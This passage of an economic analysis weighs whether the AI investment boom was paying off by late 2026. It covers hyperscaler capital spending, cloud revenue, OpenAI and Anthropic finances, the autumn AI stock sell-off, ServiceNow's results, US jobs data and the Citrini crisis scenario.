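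Nvidia had also taken on more risk. Its supply commitments had reached $390 billion, up from the $95.2 billion that had worried Michael Burry. They equaled more than 13 quarters of production costs at the latest rate, compared with about five and a half in January. The commitments will cover less than two years of costs if revenue grows as fast as Nvidia expects, but Nvidia will have far more to lose than it did in February if customers cut their budgets instead.

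### What the hyperscalers spent

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised the 2026 budgets that had alarmed investors.

| | 2026 plan in February | 2026 plan in October | Spent from July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $220 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | about $125 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

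Amazon's quarterly figure is from Bao (2026), in a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call. Alphabet's October range adds what it had already spent to what it still needed to spend to meet its plan. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts the remaining amount at $63 billion to $73 billion.

Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash that quarter, 14% less than analysts had expected, because some outside suppliers of computing power were late (Gelonghui, 2026). Together, the four companies spent about $202 billion in the quarter, nearly half of what they had spent in all of 2025.

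Melissa Otto of S&P Global's Visible Alpha expected technology companies' infrastructure spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Snider and Hammond at Goldman Sachs had expected spending growth to start slowing in the second half of 2026, but Alphabet's capital spending grew 114% over the year to the third quarter, its fastest rate in at least five quarters.

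### Where the cash came from

The February warnings about cash were right. Evercore's analysts thought Amazon's free cash flow would probably turn negative in 2026. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September, after an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its operations brought in 29% more cash than the year before, but its spending on property and equipment grew much faster.

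Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for two quarters in a row, at −$5.9 billion and then −$9.1 billion. Part of the second outflow was due to timing. Rijo calculated that items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and tax payments absorbed $17.4 billion that quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But Alphabet planned to spend even more in the last quarter of the year, and $300 billion in 2027.

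Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to −$2.1 billion over the year. Microsoft's finances were stronger, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial gap among the biggest spenders.

Alphabet made up the difference by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares from July to September, and it bought back no shares. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, called this a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

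Lango's distinction is fair, but the problem could still cause harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. Alphabet would have to honor them even if demand weakened.

### What the cloud businesses earned

The best evidence for payback comes from cloud computing, where the hyperscalers rent out much of what they build.

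| | Revenue from July to September | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

All three were growing as fast as at the start of the year or faster, and Amazon and Microsoft said they still couldn't meet demand. "Customers are gobbling it up," Andy Jassy said of Amazon's new capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy expected AWS to grow about 40% in each of the next two years.

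Together the three businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion at an annual rate. The earlier payback calculation, which assumed a five-year life and a 10% return, gives an idea of whether that was enough. Applied to Otto's totals, it gives these results:

| Year of purchase | Amount spent | Income needed each year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $404 billion | $107 billion |
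| 2026 | $790 billion | $208 billion |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | $317 billion |

The cloud companies first have to pay for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those took a third of the extra $157 billion, about $105 billion would be left, roughly what the 2025 equipment needs to earn. The 2026 equipment needs to earn twice that amount on top, although many of those chips had been running for only a few months or still had no building to go in.

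This comparison leaves out some of the benefit, because Meta and Alphabet also use AI to sell advertising. It also counts some revenue that has little to do with AI, such as ordinary data storage. Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling complete systems built around Google's own AI chips. A chip seller such as Nvidia gets its money immediately, but the buyer still has to earn back what it spent.

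Amazon's profits were also encouraging. AWS's quarterly operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion over the year, an increase of about $26 billion at an annual rate. Amazon as a whole spent about $211 billion on property and equipment over those 12 months, so the extra profit was equal to about 12% of the spending. That would be a good return if it lasted. The 12% figure understates the return because Amazon also bought warehouses, robots and satellites, but it also overstates it because companies don't start deducting the cost of equipment from profit until they use it.

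The same delay affected the others. Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. Depreciation had already grown 49% in a year, while revenue had grown 25%.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that "our investments are paying off," and the company's revenue rose 26%. But its operating profit fell 37%, mostly because of a legal settlement. Without the settlement, profit would have grown about 12%, much less than revenue, so Meta's costs were growing faster than its sales.

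### OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the cloud companies' customers were spending investors' money. OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12 or a recent quarter's by four, so it reflects recent sales rather than a full year's. OpenAI hadn't explained how it calculated its figure.

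That was still nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025. But it had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's target, which must have been around $62 billion. Forlini and others traced the report to The Wall Street Journal, whose sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

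OpenAI's losses were larger than it had expected. In February it forecast that it would burn $25 billion of cash in 2026, and by December the forecast was $45 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. OpenAI had about $130 billion in cash, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate. It had also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, according to a Korean report on its revenue (Park, 2026). If most of that falls due between 2027 and 2030, it will average nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's current revenue.

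OpenAI's cash burn makes the cloud companies' revenue growth less encouraging. The $45 billion it burned equals more than a quarter of the three companies' $157 billion in extra cloud revenue, though not all of that cash went to them. Where it did, they were earning back their spending from OpenAI's investors rather than from people who use AI. Adding OpenAI's revenue to theirs would also count some money twice, because OpenAI pays much of its revenue to the companies that run its models.

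Cloud revenue also can't show whether the businesses that buy AI profit from it. Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had grown almost sevenfold in a year. But companies may pay for a trial before they know whether it saves them money, and OpenAI's stalled revenue shows that customers won't necessarily keep increasing their spending.

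Park reported that Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI and much smaller losses. Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest offering ever, raising $81 billion at $83 a share. The price reached $115.10 soon after trading began but ended the first day at about $97. It fell to $88.91 the next day and below $83 the following week. By December 4 it was about $120, 45% above the offer price.

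The offering showed that investors would still put $81 billion into AI during a sell-off, and that they saw large differences between AI companies. The money came from new shareholders rather than customers, so it is not evidence that the spending on AI has paid back. It would have covered about five weeks of technology companies' infrastructure spending at the 2026 rate.

### The autumn sell-off

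Share prices had recovered from February's falls by the time fears about AI spending returned. Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6. Between then and November 20, they fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20 alone.

Investors had reasons to sell Nvidia that had nothing to do with whether AI spending had paid back. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive in the second week of November amid a scandal. On November 20, Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Senators later questioned Huang about whether buyers had diverted Nvidia's chips.

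The accounting investigation also makes Nvidia's reported sales somewhat less certain. Still, its customers' own accounts show large increases in spending, which suggests that most of the growth was real.

Several other events help to separate the causes:

- **Doubts about AI spending** came before the scandal. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Slower growth in its search business also contributed. On November 5 investors dumped shares tied to data centers, as Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports.
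- **Huang's departure** can't explain why other companies fell as much as Nvidia. On November 16 Nvidia lost 4.1%, but AMD lost 5.6% and Dell nearly 7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). Investors cheered when he returned the following week, but the enthusiasm soon faded. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% on November 25, as Troise reported in *AI rout drags Wall Street lower*.
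- **Bond yields** were high, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.08% in early December. Higher yields make distant profits worth less today. If investors discount future money at 11% a year instead of 10%, a profit due in ten years loses almost 9% of its value. But yields fell on November 25 and December 4, and AI shares fell anyway.
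- **Limits on chip sales to China** had less to take away than it might seem, because Nvidia's forecast already assumed no sales of data center processors there. Stricter controls could still hurt if some chips sold elsewhere were ending up in China, which was what lawmakers suspected.

Bomey also mentioned tighter credit and the November elections, in which voters backed bans on new data centers. Such bans are bad for chipmakers but might help companies that already own data centers by reducing competition.

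By a rough calculation, Nvidia accounted for about a third of the S&P 500's 11.6% fall. If it made up about 8% of the index in October, as it did in February, its 47.5% drop took nearly 4 percentage points off the index. The market would have fallen a good deal even without Nvidia.

AI shares then rebounded, and the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports that on November 27 the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008, and that investors were torn between looking for bargains and worrying about AI's costs, borrowing and returns.

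The recovery stalled on December 4. Technology stocks in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%, though five of the index's 11 sectors avoided losses, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Oracle, one of OpenAI's suppliers, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. OpenAI's stalled revenue is a more obvious reason to sell Oracle than Nvidia's late filing.

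### Whether February's sellers were right

Investors who had sold Nvidia because they expected its customers to cut spending soon had been wrong by late August, when its quarterly revenue was 41% higher than in the results after which they had sold. They looked even more wrong on October 6, when Nvidia was worth at least $5.2 trillion, up from about $4.3 trillion on February 27.

By November 20 they were right about the price. Bomey reported that Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value since its peak, which would have left it worth about $2.8 trillion, roughly a third less than on February 27. Its quarterly profit had risen by half over the same months, so investors valued the company at only about 11 times its annualized profit, down from about 25 times in February. Investors evidently doubted that the profits would last, but they had doubts about Nvidia's management and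 accounts as well as its customers.

By December 4 the answer depended on what they had sold.

| | February 27 | December 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,878.88 | 7,297.07 | +6.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 22,668.21 | 24,186.78 | +6.7% |
| Dow | 48,977.92 | 50,760.79 | +3.6% |

Anyone who sold the whole market at the end of February missed a modest gain. Those who sold Nvidia were probably still better off for selling, because its shares would have had to rise about 50% in the two weeks after November 20 to regain their February price.

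These prices don't show whether the spending will pay off. A seller can make money for the wrong reason. Someone who sold Nvidia in February for fear of falling orders would have made money when the scandal broke in November. Shareholders can also lose money on an investment that works. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers that earn exactly the 10% a year investors require. The data centers are worth what they cost, but if investors had expected them to earn much more and valued them at $150 billion, shareholders who bought at that price lose a third of their money.

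Share prices could also rise for years on hopes of future income, as they did until October, while the data centers earned too little. The equipment gives a better test, but a slow one, because chips installed at the end of 2025 will not complete a five-year life until the end of 2030.

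## Has AI displaced companies and workers so far?

By December 2026, the fears about disruption and jobs were easier to check than the fear about spending, because companies report sales every quarter and the US government counts jobs every month. ServiceNow, one of the software companies that had worried investors in February, was still growing by about a fifth a year. US unemployment was lower than in January. The clearest signs of harm were among young workers in jobs that AI can partly do, and in call centers.

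### ServiceNow's third quarter

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to handle IT requests and other routine office work. The company is a useful test because the Citrini scenario described in some detail how AI would hurt it, beginning with its third-quarter 2026 results.

The company published the real results on October 28. Revenue rose 20.5% from a year earlier to $4.11 billion, slightly more than analysts had expected. Subscriptions brought in $3.99 billion of that, up 21%, according to JRJ (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Subscription growth had slowed from 24.5% in the second quarter, according to ServiceNow (2026).

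Its profit was much weaker than its sales.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | $502 million | $277 million |
| Gross margin | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| Operating margin | 17% | 9.5% |
| Free cash flow | $592 million | $822 million |
| Write-downs of assets from acquisitions | $33 million | $198 million |
| Pay in shares | $492 million | $633 million |
| Severance | $24 million | $87 million |

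The last three costs together rose by $369 million, about twice the fall in operating profit, so most of that fall came from buying other companies and paying employees. The acquisitions probably also added revenue, so ServiceNow's existing business probably grew by less than 21%.

The fall in gross margin fits the disruption fear better. Even if all the extra acquisition write-downs counted as a cost of providing the software, they would explain only about 4 percentage points of the 7-point fall. Running AI for customers may explain some of the rest. A software company can keep every customer and still earn less from each if it has to pay for computing power that its older products didn't need.

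Demand for ServiceNow's AI products was strong. The company raised its 2026 target for the annual value of its AI contracts from $1 billion at the start of the year to $1.7 billion, about 11% of the subscription revenue it expected for 2026. But some of these contracts may have replaced other sales. If a customer cancels $1 million of ordinary licenses and signs a $1 million AI contract, the AI total rises but ServiceNow's revenue doesn't.

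### Why the shares fell by a quarter

ServiceNow's shares fell 26.5% the next day to close at $110.30, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). That took roughly $41 billion off the company's value.

*ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the fall mainly to the company's forecast for contracted revenue, the money customers have already agreed to pay over the next 12 months. This revenue is an early sign of whether customers are renewing. It had grown 21% after adjusting for currency changes, and ServiceNow expected growth to slow to 18.5% in the fourth quarter. Gina Mastantuono, the finance chief, said some customers had renewed early, which moved their contracts from the fourth quarter into the third.

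Moadel also reported that ServiceNow's revenue forecast of about $4.25 billion was well below the $4.36 billion analysts expected. But JRJ reports that the forecast covers only subscription revenue. ServiceNow's other revenue was $118 million in the third quarter, and adding that much would bring the total to about $4.37 billion. The reported shortfall probably comes from comparing subscription revenue with total revenue.

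Adjusted earnings were $1.00 a share, 2 cents less than expected. At that rate, the company would earn $4.00 a share over a year. The share price was about $150 before the results, or 37.5 times those annualized earnings, and fell to 27.6 times afterward. As in February, the price fell mostly because investors had doubts about earnings in later years and so paid less for each dollar of current earnings.

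Investors also still treated one company's outlook as evidence about other software companies. By the next morning, Salesforce had fallen 6%, Workday 5% and Adobe 3%, Moadel reported. A fund of software shares was down 5%, while one that tracks the S&P 500 was down 0.5%. The fear of disruption had persisted through eight months of results in which ServiceNow kept growing.

ServiceNow's growth is weak evidence about the heavily indebted software companies that had worried UBS, since ServiceNow could be taking customers from some of them. Trouble at those companies can also take a long time to become a default. Suppose a company owes $200 million at 10% interest and can't pay this year's $20 million in interest. If its lender agrees to add the interest to the loan, the company owes $220 million and hasn't defaulted. The lender has avoided a loss for now, but it now depends even more on the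 company's customers renewing.

### The jobs figures

Economists called the latest official jobs report, for November, confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

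The payroll count and the unemployment rate come from different surveys. The government asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, and asks households who is working or looking for work. A person who stops looking no longer counts as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job.

A shrinking labor force explains much of the change in the unemployment rate over the year. The number of people with jobs fell by 123,000, but the labor force, which also includes people looking for work, fell by more than a million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It went from 62.5% of the adult population to 61.8%. If that share had stayed at 62.5% and the same number of people had jobs, unemployment would have been about 5.1%.

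AI probably did not cause people to leave the labor force, at least not in the way investors feared in February. The bureau found little net change since January in the share of people in the labor force, so nearly all of the drop came before the Citrini memo and Block's layoffs. Unemployment has fallen since January with little change in that share.

In November, 1.9 million people had been unemployed for less than five weeks, 623,000 fewer than a year earlier. A wave of layoffs would show up first in this group. Graduates also did no worse than other workers, at least among people aged 25 and over. If AI were displacing workers, graduates should do worse, because they hold most of the office jobs it might replace.

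| Education | Unemployment, November 2025 | Unemployment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| High school | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Some college | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 2.9% | 2.4% |

These rates would not capture one of Citrini's main worries. The product manager in the memo who becomes an Uber driver counts as employed, although her pay has fallen by three-quarters. The government also counts people who work part time because they can't get full-time work. There were 4.5 million in November, 384,000 fewer than in October. But that count also leaves out people who drive full time for low pay.

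Weak hiring was a bigger problem than layoffs. Employers had added an average of only 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, and health care accounted for 30,000 of those. Financial companies had cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Those cuts are consistent with AI replacing office workers, but they began well before the tools that alarmed investors in 2026. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

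Job openings rose over the same period. Employers had 7.739 million unfilled jobs in October, the most since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The increase was largest in finance and professional services, both of which Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) described as vulnerable to AI. Openings were 4.6% of all filled and unfilled jobs, up from a low of 4.0% in December 2025.

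This is some of the best evidence against the fear that AI will take jobs, because a company that expected AI to do the work would have little reason to advertise for people. But the survey sorts openings by industry rather than occupation, so a bank's opening for a security guard counts as a finance opening. Employers also hired 104,000 fewer people in October than in September, even as openings rose, so some may have been advertising jobs they were in no hurry to fill.

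### Young workers and call centers

Serious job losses in a small group can be hard to see in national figures. If a group that makes up 2% of US workers lost 13% of its jobs, that would be about 425,000 jobs. If half of the people who lost them found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Researchers therefore compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with occupations in which it can't.

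The best-known evidence of harm is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 until mid-2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

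A relative decline can be larger than the actual fall in employment. If employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 94 while employment in other jobs rises from 100 to 108, the relative decline is 13%, although employment in exposed jobs has fallen by only 6%.

The study also adjusted for changes that affected a whole company, so if a technology company cut all kinds of jobs because interest rates rose, those cuts wouldn't count as an effect of AI. The adjustment can't rule out every other cause, though. Technology companies hired an unusually large number of junior programmers in 2021 and 2022, and might have cut back on them in particular even without AI.

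Two other studies found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the tools appeared, and found no significant difference in pay or hours. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, and that part of the change had begun before ChatGPT.

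These findings are compatible because a company can stop hiring juniors without changing its existing employees' pay or hours, and the youngest workers in exposed jobs are too few to change the national mix of jobs much. But the data in all three studies end in 2025 or earlier, before AI agents could do many of the longer tasks that worried investors in 2026.

Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centers found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

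That resembles the move to lower-paid work in the Citrini scenario, but it has been slow. A 5.3% fall in a little under three years is less than 2% a year, and call centers have enough ordinary turnover to cut staff at that rate without layoffs. Answering customers' questions is also one of the jobs best suited to chatbots, so most other office jobs would probably shrink more slowly at first.

### Whether other companies followed Block

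When Jack Dorsey cut nearly half of Block's staff in February, he predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In early December, with almost three months left, the forecast was far from coming true.

US private employers have roughly 135 million workers. If companies employing a tenth of those workers had cut 40% of their staff, as Block did, 5.4 million people would have lost their jobs. Only 6.9 million people were unemployed for any reason in November, about 900,000 fewer than a year earlier. Irwin also reported that the layoff rate was steady in October.

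ServiceNow was more typical. Its severance costs more than tripled to $87 million, but if each departing employee cost $100,000, that would cover only 870 people, or about 3% of the more than 26,000 employees it had at the end of 2024. Its operating expenses rose 22%, and it spent more on sales and research. It was replacing or rearranging some staff while the company as a whole kept expanding.

Dorsey may have been right about Block but wrong about other companies. Even if Block does very well with 6,000 people, earlier overhiring would explain that as well as AI would. Companies that hired carefully are a better test of his forecast. If it is right, they would cut jobs too, and layoffs would rise across the whole economy.

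### The Citrini scenario's markers for 2026

Most events in Citrini's scenario *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* happen in 2027 and 2028, but it includes several figures for the second half of 2026.

| | Citrini's version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 in October | Almost 8,000 | About 7,728 on October 28 |
| Nasdaq in October | Above 30,000 | Nasdaq-100 at about 29,561 on October 28 |
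| Hyperscalers' capex | $150–200 billion a quarter | About $202 billion in the third quarter |
| ServiceNow's growth | Growth in net new contracts slows from 23% to 14% | Growth in subscription revenue slows from 24.5% to 21% |
| ServiceNow's shares after its results | Down 18% | Down 26.5% |
| Job openings in October | Below 5.5 million | 7.739 million |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
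| Office job openings | Collapsing | Rising in finance and professional services |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Starts falling from 4.3% to 3.2% | 5.08% in early December |

The October index levels are from 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). Citrini didn't specify which Nasdaq index it meant. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's 100 largest companies outside finance, came within 2% of 30,000. The broader Nasdaq Composite was at about 24,400 in mid-November.

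Citrini's 14% growth figure for ServiceNow is also for net new contract value, while the company's 21% is for revenue. Net new contract value is the yearly value of contracts a company adds, minus those it loses. If a company with $100 million of contracts adds a net $20 million one year and $22.8 million the next, its additions grow 14% in the second year, but its total grows 19%. ServiceNow's 21% revenue growth therefore doesn't show that Citrini's 14% was wrong, and the real slowdown may have been fairly similar to the one Citrini described.

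In October, 7.1 million people were unemployed, or 4.1% of the labor force, fewer than in the memo's scenario. The scenario's 5.5 million job openings and 1.7 unemployed people per opening imply about 9.4 million unemployed, or 5.5%. In the memo, government bond yields fall because investors expect people to spend less and buy bonds in response. Actual yields rose as investors worried about inflation and expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

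Citrini came closest on the markers that were easiest to predict. Anyone who expected the AI boom to continue would have predicted higher share prices and more data center spending, whether or not they expected mass layoffs. A fall in office job openings would have been much better evidence for Citrini's scenario, because an ordinary boom wouldn't cause one.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. James van Geelen of Citrini gave the scenario a 10% to 15% chance, so the calculation starts at 12%. If an S&P 500 close to 8,000 was equally likely with or without the scenario, seeing it leaves the chance at 12%. If job openings as high as October's had a 5% chance with the scenario under way and a 50% chance without it, seeing them lowers the chance to a little over 1%. The inputs are guesses, but almost any reasonable ones would make job openings count for more than the index.

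That applies to the scenario on Citrini's dates. Its mechanism, in which layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs, could still operate later. Someone who predicted in 2005 that bad mortgages would cause a banking crisis in 2006 would have been too early but right about the danger. AI could improve as quickly as Citrini supposed while companies took three more years to reorganize around it, as Citadel Securities' Frank Flight expected. But each year that AI improves and office hiring holds up makes the mechanism less likely too.

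A closer match between the stock market and the memo wouldn't have confirmed the memo's account of the cause. The S&P 500 fell after October, as it does in the memo, but chipmakers and data center companies led the fall. In the memo, those companies keep doing well, and the trouble comes from customers who have lost their jobs. ServiceNow's share price fell even further than Citrini imagined, but without the 15% staff cut or the wave of canceled licenses that cause the fall in the memo.

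Citrini also wrote that pay, adjusted for inflation, would fall for most of 2026. Average hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November, so inflation-adjusted pay fell if prices rose faster than that. Higher oil prices could have caused such a fall, so it would not by itself show that AI had replaced workers.

The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, as Brown reported, while employers were adding jobs at a rate of only about 0.5% a year. Output per worker must therefore have risen quickly. Citrini described a similar productivity boom just before its crisis, but economists who expect AI to make most people better off also predict one.

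### The Federal Reserve's three scenarios

Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said on November 16 that Fed staff had begun studying three scenarios for how AI might affect the economy. He called the scenarios illustrations, not forecasts. In *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, Pringle (2026) compared this work to the planning that banks do. Warsh referred to AI as "SI", for super intelligence, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term.

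Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes a best case in which AI raises productivity and workers and owners of capital share the benefits. Growth stays above its long-run average, and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In the second scenario, growth is also above average, but AI replaces some workers who can't easily move to new jobs, so unemployment rises.

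In the third scenario, after heavy investment and a long rise in share prices, investors lower their expectations of what AI will earn, shares fall and the economy slows. Warsh said this would bring "a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). He apparently thought workers had more to fear from AI investment failing than from AI replacing them.

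None of the three matches the Citrini scenario, in which AI succeeds but the economy shrinks. In Warsh's version, the economy keeps growing when AI replaces workers.

The Fed usually cuts interest rates when unemployment rises, which encourages people to borrow and spend. That could help after a fall in share prices, when people are spending too little, but, as Citrini pointed out, it would do less for workers AI had replaced.

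Rate cuts would also be difficult while prices were rising quickly. Many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data center construction for part of the inflation, Rugaber reported, but Warsh didn't mention inflation in the speech. He had previously argued that AI would make the economy more efficient and so allow lower rates. Traders expected higher rates, according to Xinhua.
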